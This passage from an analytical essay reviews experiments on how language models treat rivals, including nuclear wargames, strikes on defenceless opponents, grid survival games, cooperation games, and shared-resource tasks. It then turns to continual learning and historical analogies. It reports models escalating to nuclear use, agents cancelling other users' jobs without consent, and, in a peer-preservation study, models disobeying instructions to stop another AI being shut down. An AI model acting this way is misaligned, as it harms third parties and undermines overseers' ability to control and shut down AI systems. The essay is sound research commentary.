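GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline, even as it lost territory. In games with a deadline, it often waited and then escalated sharply near the end. In one contest for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, so it launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

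A deadline matters for the same reason as a closing window in the arguments about striking first. A leader who can still recover next turn has a reason not to escalate now, but on the last turn that reason is gone. However, the games with deadlines also used different stories from those without, some involving threats to the state's survival, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The percentages also come from very few games.

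The rules allowed peace. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and finished in 16 turns.

### First strikes and reading an opponent

One scenario comes close to a Hobbesian trap. Payne told each leader that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack, that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. A leader who fully believes this should strike, because there is almost no chance of peace anyway.

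Gemini took the warning literally and launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn, the only time any model deliberately did so. Claude was more sceptical, because it noticed that another part of its briefing described the intelligence as having significant gaps. It opened by choosing to return to the starting positions, then later built up pressure gradually and won. A few games can't show that scepticism is the better policy, but they do show that a lot can depend on whether an agent questions the evidence for an attack. A superintelligence would presumably be better at spotting false evidence, unless a rival with similar abilities had produced it.

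The models were less good at adapting to each other during a game. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At middle and high levels, its actions were more extreme than its announcements 60% to 70% of the time. Its opponents could see its recent record but still failed to adjust. In one game, GPT-5.2 recognised that its opponent was likely to read restraint as weakness, but it continued to show restraint. This is an early sign that a model can fail to act on its own judgement.

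In another game, Gemini noted on the final turn that GPT-5.2 usually did less than it announced, and predicted a purely conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had described its opponent's habit correctly, but its prediction didn't allow for GPT-5.2 acting differently on the last turn. This was a failure to learn within a single game, and learning within a game is easier than passing a lesson from one generation of agents to the next.

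Accidents made it even harder to judge an opponent. They occurred on 46 turns, and the models could have explained them in their public statements, but none ever told its opponent that an escalation was unintended. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

### How far the rules produced the results

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the experiment. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and the simulation's accident rule escalated it. Accidents could only make an action more extreme, and they affected 18 of the 21 games. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of an accident, a side that takes ten of them has a 65% chance of at least one.

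The same rule may have inflated the figure for tactical nuclear use, since an accident could turn a deployment of nuclear weapons into a strike. The figure may also be too high because Payne counts every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike. Some of the higher steps are threats against cities, so a game could count towards the 95% without anyone firing a nuclear weapon.

The scoring matters more than the accidents. Territory decided who won. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. War wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. A side could lose by making concessions, so it isn't surprising that no model made any. GPT-5.2's restraint in the games without a deadline is more informative than the other models' aggression, because the rules penalized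 restraint.

The briefings also encouraged escalation. The leaders read, for example, that backing down would cause allies to defect, or that they might not get another chance to challenge the established power. The briefings described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. When Gemini, playing that leader, called its reputation for unpredictability a tool, it was partly repeating its instructions.

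Payne anticipated this objection. Every model played both leaders and kept its style whichever side it was on, and models with identical briefings behaved very differently. This is good evidence that the briefings don't explain the differences between models. But the briefings could still have made all three more aggressive, and only a comparison with more neutral briefings could rule that out.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to how others have interpreted such games. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that a game between language models provides data only about language models. They also think we should expect the models to escalate. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or tolerate defeat. Governments also exaggerate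 in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would use them.

The first point matters little here, since the question is how AIs behave, not how people do. The second matters more, because if models escalate because of what strategists happened to write, their behaviour is weak evidence of what intelligence by itself leads to. A superintelligence that worked out its own strategy might escalate either less or more.

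The details of the scenario also affect how models behave. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes giving a model specific situations, such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, along with historical cases and military doctrine. Nuclear use in these simulations was usually limited, and most wars ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

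In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) agrees that no one is about to give a chatbot control of nuclear weapons, but argues that these games are worth studying because deception, reputation management and context-dependent risk-taking could matter wherever AI makes important decisions. This argument depends on the patterns holding up beyond the 21 games played, which Payne acknowledges are too few to give firm statistics, but not on the exact rate of nuclear use.

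Jensen and colleagues asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, with no opponent or score, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

These rates are closer to Payne's than they look, because they are percentages of answers, while his is a percentage of games. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, a game would have a 45% chance of including it at least once. That is still less than half of Payne's 95%, and the scoring and briefings could explain much of the gap. The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about a crisis five times, all five answers agreed in only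 43% of cases.

### Destroying a rival that can't fight back

In Payne's games, a leader could win without destroying anyone, and its opponent could usually hit back. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed the risk of retaliation to test something closer to pure elimination. A model advised a state in the last of ten rounds of a contest over a resource. The state could eliminate its rival with nuclear weapons, and the rival had none and couldn't retaliate. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and didn't mention civilians or ethics.

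In one version, the state is losing and can win only by launching. In another, it holds 55% of the resource to its rival's 10% and will win without launching. Each model faced each version 30 times. The table shows the share of runs in which each model launched.

| Model | Losing, in English | Already winning, in English | Already winning, in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
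| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Three other models, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, launched in every English run of both versions.

This setup resembles Omohundro's chess robot, whose goal is to win and which loses nothing by killing. A launch removes the last doubt about the outcome and carries no penalty within the game. For that tiny benefit, four of the nine models eliminated a harmless rival every time in English. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, although it also learned from human writing and could follow the same strategic argument. So neither strategic reasoning nor learning from human writing alone determines whether a model eliminates a harmless rival.

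Even Opus, despite its restraint, launched in 90% of the English runs in which it was losing. An agent would act this way if it put some fixed weight on the lives at stake and much more weight on winning. A superintelligence with such values might spare a rival it had already beaten but destroy one that stood in its way.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on how often Sonnet launched. When Touchent told Sonnet to write out its analysis in English, Sonnet's launch rate in the winning position rose from 40% to 93%. The same English prompt with an instruction to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37%. In the original English runs, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 cases where its reasoning used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. The moral reasoning may have prevented launches, but the correlation doesn't prove this, because a model produces its reasoning and its decision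 together.

Behaviour that changes this much with the language of the reasoning is weak evidence of a settled attitude to rivals. GPT-5.2 eliminated a helpless rival almost every time in Touchent's experiment, yet it was the most restrained of the three models in Payne's games without a deadline. It may be cautious mainly when an enemy can retaliate or when there is time to recover. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. A model that launches in a game might not do so if it thought real people would die.

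### Scarcity and the chance of meeting again

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave their models no goal. The models controlled agents on a grid. Agents lost energy with every step and died when they ran out. An agent could collect energy, share it, or kill another agent and take its energy. When food was plentiful, agents often shared.

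In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini 2.5 models did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. Because there was no other food, an agent that killed the other could at most roughly double its remaining time.

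Masumori and Ikegami see this as evidence of a survival instinct picked up from human writing, but their other results make that doubtful. When they added one sentence telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials, apparently to survive, but when told to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly poison zone, it obeyed every time. There were also probably only six trials for each attack rate, since all the rates are multiples of a sixth. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time.

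Whether rivals expect to meet again also affects how they treat each other. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which models played against each other and against simple programs. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. These payoffs are the ones in Salib and Goldstein's table divided by 1,000. After each round, the match had a fixed chance of ending, which the players knew.

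In theory, whether cooperating scores more points than defecting depends on the chance of another round. Suppose the opponent cooperates until someone betrays it and then defects forever, and let d be the probability of another round. Cooperating throughout scores 3 / (1 − d) points on average. Defecting from the start scores 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + d / (1 − d). Cooperating scores at least as many points as defecting when d is 0.5 or more.

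| Chance that the match ends after each round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 75% | 4 | about 5.3 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the theory recommends. It cooperated in 85% of its moves when a match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, but in only 2% when the chance was 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88% of its moves at the 10% chance and 96% at the 75% chance. Payne and Alloui-Cros replaced low scorers with copies of high scorers after each phase, so in the shorter matches GPT-4o mini was soon eliminated, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. In a tournament where models from three companies made up most of the players and the chance of ending was 10%, all three cooperated more than 92% of the time.

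The models had instructions to maximize their scores, so Gemini's defections needn't reflect ill will. But its change of behaviour is a reason to interpret a good record cautiously. An AI that has cooperated for years with rivals it expected to meet again may have given little evidence of what it would do if it could destroy one, because it would never face that rival again.

### Sharing resources without orders to compete

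Most real AI agents are more likely to become rivals because their users want the same limited resource than because they are fighting a war. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied such cases with much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. In one of its four environments, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent that runs jobs overnight, and all the agents share a computing budget that is too small for everyone. Any agent can cancel or shrink another's jobs.

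Agents from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba often cancelled rivals' jobs without consent, averaging 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59, and Opus 5 never did it. Sonnet 5 also judged whether there had been consent, so a second judge would make the comparison more reliable. Cancelling a rival's job takes away its resources without damaging the rival itself, so this is a mild case of outcompeting, far from elimination. Runs with such interference also tended to complete more valuable work, so it usually helped the group as a whole.

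The groups did badly mostly because too few agents acted. In teams of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents took any action, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. A single Opus 5 agent serving all the users achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team of separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30%. Agents that spare their rivals can therefore still work badly as a group.

In another test, agents handled urgent calls to a fully booked clinic, where helping an urgent patient meant moving someone else's routine appointment. Agents running on Opus 5 often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead, after the deadline. Here the agents needed to be more willing to take a slot from another patient.

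Agents in a third environment did better with a shared rule. They competed to get software changes approved before a release, and teams of Claude models achieved about 80% of the best possible value. When Paliskara and colleagues gave a team leader and every agent the same order of priority, and had the leader drop the lowest-priority item at the start, the teams achieved 97%. Superintelligences dividing up matter might also benefit from an agreed order, but these agents had no reason to fight over theirs because they had no stake in the outcome beyond their users' requests.

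### What the designs reward

The experiments gave their models very different reasons to harm a rival, and different reasons not to:

| Experiment | What the setup rewarded | What harming the rival could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Taking more extreme action than the opponent | Weakened forces and retaliation |
| Touchent | Winning | Nothing |
| Masumori and Ikegami | No stated goal, but killing supplied energy | Nothing, if the attack came first |
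| Payne and Alloui-Cros | A high score | Retaliation, if the match continued |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Completing one's own user's requests | No built-in penalty |

A model that harms its rival in the first two designs may only be doing what the experimenter asked. Harming a rival without instructions to win, as GPT-4o did on the grid, is more worrying. Restraint is easiest to interpret when it puts the model at a disadvantage, as when GPT-5.2 lost games by holding back. An agent that leaves its rivals alone when it has little to gain from harming them may just be indifferent.

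None of these experiments let the models make a binding deal. In some, the models could announce intentions or send messages, but they couldn't inspect each other's code, hand over a deposit or build a joint successor. The experiments therefore show how models behave when they have to trust or fight each other, and a model that escalates under those conditions might have accepted an enforceable treaty. An experimenter could test this by letting the players in Payne's game sign an agreement to divide the territory, which the simulation would enforce if both sides signed.

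Greater ability could make an agent more or less likely to attack its rivals. A more capable agent might be less easily swayed by one sentence in its instructions, and it could find ways to disarm a rival that the experimenters hadn't listed. But it would also be better at finding a safe way to win, and the chance to win safely led several models to launch in Touchent's test. We can't extrapolate a trend from these experiments to a superintelligence, because they use different models in different games and none of them measures how ability alone changes the treatment of rivals.

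### Models that protect other models

Some models protect another AI even when nobody has asked them to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes tests on eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. All eight disobeyed their instructions in order to keep another model from being shut down. They did so even when they recognised the other model as uncooperative, though more often when it had been cooperative. Fortune (2026) reports two possible explanations from the researchers. The models may be imitating the way people protect others, or they may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

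The protected models weren't competing with their protectors for anything, so these tests don't show how an AI would treat a real rival. If the aversion extended to rivals, it would make elimination less likely. But it could also put humans in a worse position, because people who hope that one AI will help shut down another may face both if the first protects the second.

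## What learning from a past mistake requires

In Payne's war games, Claude's opponents could see that it often did more than it had announced, yet they failed to adjust. Keeping a record of a mistake isn't enough to learn from it. An agent must also draw the right inference from the record and let that inference influence its next decision.

Suppose the pi agent once lost ten stars by attacking a rival that had armed only to defend itself. It might lose the record of this. It might keep the record but conclude that it should have attacked sooner. Or it might understand exactly what went wrong and attack the next rival anyway, because of what it wants. The first two are failures of memory and reasoning, and we would expect a superintelligence to be much better than people at both.

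### Keeping the record

People's memories fade and change, and the people who remember a war eventually die. Books last longer, but each generation has to read them and decide whether to believe them. A computer can store every surviving document and copy it exactly, but it may still fail to recall the relevant one when it is needed.

A current language model can hold a lesson in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its context (the text it can read while it responds), or outside files. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they release it, so feedback in a chat doesn't change them. The model can use the feedback until the conversation ends. It then loses everything it learned there, which a forum post, *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, compares to a form of amnesia. An agent can save notes to a file before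 then, but a note helps only if the agent later finds it and sees that it applies.

Retraining can put a lesson into a model's weights, but it can also erase others. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting. Training changes the weights to improve performance on a new task, but old tasks depend on the same weights, so performance on them can fall sharply. Continual learning is the attempt to keep adding knowledge without this loss.

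Marek, Cho and colleagues showed the effect in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), using a tiny model that learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and a variant of addition. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. The researchers then had the model generate examples of the old tasks before each new stage, and mixed these into the training. The forgetting disappeared, although nobody had stored any of the original examples.

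This remedy is limited by the model's capacity. When Marek and colleagues trained a small model on so much English text that it had almost no capacity left, it could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. Larger models with spare capacity forgot much less. A superintelligence would presumably have plenty, so this kind of forgetting needn't be a permanent weakness of AI.

Other methods also look promising, though none has settled the matter. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports much less forgetting with sparse updates than with ordinary retraining. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had a model act as its own teacher, and it learned several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones. But *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that a related form of self-teaching, though good for specialising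 in one task, was fragile for continual learning.

An AI can lose lessons about how to behave in the same way it loses skills. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns that a model that can forget old abilities could also forget its safety training, which is stored in the same weights. Hou and colleagues describe a benchmark in which training models on one new task after another eroded both their safety training and their general ability. An AI could therefore keep a complete record of why it should not attack its rivals and still lose the habit of holding back.

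### Using what was kept

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether AI agents benefit from their own experience. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) gave agents long series of related problems in six fields, including disease forecasting and poker. They compared each agent's score with its score when it started every problem afresh, and calculated the gain as a share of the possible improvement. The best system achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement, which would raise a score of 40 out of 100 to about 55.

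That system was a model that kept its whole history in view. The same model gained only 18.2% when it had to rely on its own notes. Asawa and colleagues found that stored memories often did harm, because the agents generalised from too little or held on to beliefs that were no longer true. In one task, agents answered questions about an unfamiliar database whose table names and formats changed halfway through. They often stuck to what they had learned early, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. An AI that had studied a rival for years could make the same mistake after the rival changed its goals.

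*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on machine-learning research problems with a default limit of 30 minutes each. One copy of each agent kept its files and conversation from earlier problems, and another started fresh every time. Experience helped the agents start quickly but did little for their final scores. A quarter of the way through, the experienced agents led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five experienced agents were still ahead. Part of the early lead came from the scoring, since an agent had zero points until it submitted a working solution.

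These abilities are improving fast. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that models barely improved over as many as 30 attempts at an obscure board game and rarely tried new strategies. By October, Epoch AI's page for the same test, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, showed that Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten attempts than with two. Other leading models gained two or three. A superintelligence would not necessarily be as poor at learning from experience as the models of early 2026.

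These conditions also make learning easy, because the agent faces the same kind of problem many times, gets a clear score, and survives every failure. An agent deciding whether to destroy a rival would have none of these advantages.

### Why more memory does not end repeated mistakes

Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, argued in 2023 that a better memory would not end repeated mistakes. A system that notices more similarities between the present and the past also notices more false ones. New kinds of agent also make errors that no record of older agents would contain.

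Having more past conflicts to learn from can make it harder to pick out the relevant ones. Suppose an agent compares a new rival with 1,000 past conflicts, of which ten are relevant. It recognises nine of the ten but also wrongly picks out 5% of the others, which makes about 50 false matches. If it searches 100,000 conflicts and still only ten are relevant, it finds the same nine along with about 5,000 false matches. A superintelligence would probably make false matches less often, but to keep them to about 50, its error rate would have to fall a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%.

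An agent can normally rule out false patterns by testing them on more cases, but there are very few cases of one great power deciding whether to destroy another, and those cases differ in many ways.

A superintelligence could learn little from human history about new errors that might arise among agents that can copy themselves, read each other's code or rewrite their own goals. For example, two AIs could start a war by each binding themselves irrevocably to a demand. Human leaders have rarely been able to start a war this way because they can usually back down. A superintelligence could reason about such dangers in advance, but it would rely on theory rather than on anyone's experience.

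### What Carthage, 1914 and the atomic monopoly seem to teach

Carthage, a trading power in what is now Tunisia, lost two long wars to Rome in the third century BC. The peace of 201 BC left it with ten warships and a debt to pay off over fifty years, and banned it from going to war without Rome's permission. In our terms, Rome had contained and largely disarmed its rival. Carthage recovered as a trading city but not as a military power, and around 150 BC it broke the treaty by fighting a war against its neighbour Numidia, which it lost.

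Some Romans, most famously the senator Cato, had been calling for Carthage's destruction. In 149 BC Rome demanded hostages and then all of the city's weapons. The Carthaginians handed them over, hoping for peace. Rome then ordered them to abandon the city and settle at least ten miles from the sea. They refused, rearmed as best they could, and held out until 146 BC, when the Romans destroyed the city and sold the survivors into slavery.

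An agent seeking dominance might conclude that it works to promise a rival safety, disarm it, and then destroy it, as Rome did to Carthage. An agent seeking safety could conclude that Rome didn't need to destroy Carthage, because containment had already kept Rome safe for half a century and Carthage was too weak to beat Numidia. It could also agree with Cato that Carthage had to be destroyed, since Carthage never threatened Rome again. The Greek historian Polybius, who was present at the city's fall, recorded that Greeks at the time disagreed about whether Rome had been prudent or had become greedy for power.

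A weaker agent would learn from the loser's experience never to hand over its weapons in return for a promise, which would make it harder for any later power to contain a rival peacefully. Rome's success in this case may therefore have set a bad precedent for everyone else, including strong agents that would rather disarm their rivals than kill them.

Before 1914, German leaders watched Russia build railways and enlarge its army under a programme due to finish around 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, reportedly told the foreign secretary in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight while it still had a chance of winning. This is the shift in power that makes a rising side's promises worthless. Germany defeated Russia, which left the war in March 1918 after two revolutions. But Germany's other enemies beat it that November, and about two million German soldiers died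 in the war.

An agent seeking dominance could infer from this that Germany attacked too late, and should have struck in 1905, when Russia was weak from its defeat by Japan. It could also infer that Germany should first have made sure nobody would aid Russia. An agent seeking safety would probably put more weight on the result, which was far worse for Germany than living beside a stronger Russia would probably have been. It might also ask how reliable the forecast was, since the forecast assumed the Russian state would hold together.

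Neither agent can be sure it has identified the mistake. Historians still disagree about whether German leaders acted mainly from fear of Russia, from ambition, or from a belief that the war would stay small. The lesson is about judging a rival's growth if fear was the cause, but about how conflicts spread if the leaders expected a small war. And nobody can say whether Russia would have had its revolutions without the war.

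The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but it never attacked the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, argued that a truly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's ability to make such weapons before that state became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

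The American atomic monopoly was probably a smaller opportunity than it looks to an agent seeking dominance, which would see it as the greatest missed opportunity in history. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty two years later, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. An American military study concluded in 1949 that even a planned atomic attack on 70 cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. American intelligence also thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953, but it came in 1949, so a government that had planned to strike at the last moment would have been four years late. The agent might conclude from this error that it should strike long before a rival looks dangerous.

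An agent seeking safety would point out that the feared nuclear war never came, but this is weaker evidence of a low risk than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war was 0.1% in each of the 42 years from 1949 to 1991, the world had a 96% chance of avoiding one. If the risk was 2% a year, the world still had a 43% chance of avoiding one. The absence of war therefore favours the lower estimate by only a little more than two to one. The agent could learn more from near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, because they show how a war could have started.

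With so few cases, an agent can also find a pattern to support almost any conclusion. Suppose it looks for yes-or-no features that separate the two attacks from the one case of restraint. Having a president is one such feature, since only the country that held back had one. If a feature is equally likely to be present or absent in each case, it has a one in four chance of separating them by luck, so about 2,000 out of 8,000 such features would fit.

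The two agents reach different conclusions partly because they disagree about what counts as a mistake. The agent seeking dominance counts a rival's survival as a failure even if the rival never does any harm. Reading more documents might correct the agents' beliefs about Soviet defences or Russian railways, but it wouldn't settle that disagreement.

### A record written by survivors

The losers of a war of elimination leave few records behind. According to Pliny the Elder, the Roman Senate gave Carthage's libraries to African kings and ordered a Latin translation of only one work, Mago's farming manual. Almost everything we can read about the city's last years comes from Greeks and Romans. A superintelligence could compare these texts more carefully than any historian, but it couldn't recover what the Carthaginian leaders privately intended if nobody wrote it down or every copy burned.

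Later writers select again from the records that survive. The forum essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* looks for historical parallels to thirteen dangers of superintelligence, and includes the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. It selects cases in which serious harm followed, which is a fair way to show that something can happen but not how often it does. The list would look the same whether strong powers had crushed weak ones in 50 of 60 encounters or in 50 of 5,000. An AI that learned mostly from such lists would expect conquest too often and might therefore strike first out of fear.

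The record can also make restraint look safer than it is. Suppose 1,000 agents each spare a rival, and 10% of the rivals later destroy the agent that spared them. The 900 survivors will all report that sparing a rival did no harm.

An agent that always destroys its rivals never finds out which of them were harmless. Suppose the pi agent believes that 30% of the agents it meets would attack it, when the true figure is 1%. If it destroys a hundred of them on sight, it won't see whether they would have attacked, so it will have no reason to change its estimate. Sparing and watching a few weak ones would soon reveal the error.

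Rome and Carthage could learn from their first two wars because both survived them. Carthage lost the first largely at sea, and in the second its general Hannibal invaded Italy by land. Rome destroyed Carthage in the third, so Carthage could not try another approach. A superintelligence might avoid this problem by simulating wars or by studying smaller conflicts that both sides survive. But a simulated rival behaves as the superintelligence's model of it predicts, so a mistaken belief about rivals could carry over into the simulation.

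### Passing lessons between generations of AI agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether groups of language models could learn from their predecessors. Twelve copies of a model played 12 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, one player could give some of its resources to the other, who received twice the amount. The same two players never met again, but the giver could see how generous its partner had recently been, and how that partner's own earlier partner had behaved. After the last round, the six richest players survived. Six new players read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. The process ran for ten generations.

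In one experiment, groups of language models played a game in which everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each player can do better by taking without giving. Only groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved over the generations, and they did so in only three of five runs. Groups of GPT-4o became steadily less generous. In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation players gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Small differences at the start may have decided what later generations learned, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

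The design has the same bias as human history. New players read advice only from the richest half of the previous generation and never saw what the poorest half had tried. If a player got rich by exploiting generous partners, its successors learned to do the same, even as the whole group grew poorer. A fairer test of learning from mistakes would also show new players the strategies that failed and explain what went wrong.

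These models are now old. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to test whether agents cooperate better when they can remember more. They had seven models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. The models knew that another round was very likely and were told to maximize their long-term rewards. More memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or more as long as the players could see at least two past rounds.

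The table gives the share of cooperative choices in four of the combinations.

| Model and game | No memory | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A short memory helped players a great deal because it let them reward cooperation and answer betrayal. With a long memory, they kept responding to a single betrayal and the retaliation after it for many rounds, and this lowered their own rewards. In a game about trust, the average reward of the model Gemma-3-12B fell from 8.59 with two rounds of memory to 5.19 with 80.

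Liu and colleagues checked whether the models were merely struggling with long texts. They gave the models 80 rounds of history but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of cooperation. All five models they tested became substantially more cooperative, so the content of the memory mattered, not just its length. A rival that could edit an agent's records might therefore be able to make it trust when it shouldn't.

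More reasoning often reduced cooperation. In the game where reasoning hurt it most, Llama-3.3-70B, given 80 rounds of memory, cooperated every time when it answered immediately but only 7% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. The written reasoning often listed past betrayals, which may have made retaliation easier to justify. These are fairly small open models, and the strongest current models may handle a long history better. But GPT-OSS-120B's results show that size alone didn't prevent the problem.

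The researchers also trained one of the weaker models, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences. With 80 rounds of memory, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in the public goods game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it was not trained on. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. However, 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have partly learned to cooperate regardless of what had happened before. Ignoring past behavior in this way works well against a copy of itself, but would be a mistake against a rival that took advantage of it.

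## Whether knowing about past wrongs would change what a superintelligence wants

Even if the pi agent knew every fact about past conquests and genocides and reasoned about them without error, it could draw either a strategic lesson or a moral one. For example, Nazi Germany's persecution of Jews drove out physicists, some of whom later helped its enemies build the atomic bomb. The pi agent might conclude that a government planning a genocide should keep its physicists until it has won the war. Or it might conclude that nobody should murder millions of people, even if the killers would lose nothing by it. Only the moral lesson would protect a rival that the pi agent could destroy without risk.

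Valuing the historical record wouldn't be enough to make a superintelligence keep us alive either. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it could kill people and store a digital file of how their atoms used to be arranged.

### The argument that a superintelligence would be moral

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines an argument that Olle Häggström described in 2018. Applied to rivals, it goes like this:

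1. Some acts are wrong, whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. A superintelligence would find out which acts these are.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is motivated not to do it.
4. Destroying a peaceful rival is wrong.
5. Therefore, a superintelligence would be motivated not to destroy a peaceful rival.

Philosophers call the belief in such moral truths moral realism, and the claim that moral judgements always motivate is a strong form of moral internalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. The argument therefore depends on a combination of views that most specialists probably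 don't hold, although a survey can't show who is right.

Even if all superintelligences came to agree about morality, their shared morality might not protect others. Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* describes how they might discover a God or a cosmic purpose that changes what they want. Humans might be irrelevant to that God or purpose. A superintelligence designed to be friendly could then reluctantly disregard people, and we might be worse off than if it had never learned the truth.

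The motive might also be weak. Many internalists accept that other motives can outweigh a moral one. The pi agent could feel some reluctance to destroy the paperclip agent and still do it if that let it compute enough additional digits of pi.

### Whether beliefs can change desires

David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. People should revise beliefs that don't fit the world, but they can try to change the world to fit their desires. On this view, learning more can show an agent how to get what it wants without giving it any reason to want something else.

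Facts change some desires. A reader who commented on the Oxford University Press essay gave the example of someone who wants a glass of gin, learns that the glass contains petrol, and no longer wants to drink it, but that person still wants gin. Similarly, the pi agent might stop wanting to attack a rival if it learned that attacking would leave it with fewer digits, but it would still want digits.

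Internalists can reply that the pi agent hasn't really understood that killing is wrong if it doesn't care. Dung considers a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on ethics but feels no urge to act on them. A strong internalist would say that this professor uses moral words without making sincere moral judgements. By the same standard, a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips would merely have been insincere, which, as Dung remarks, is no comfort.

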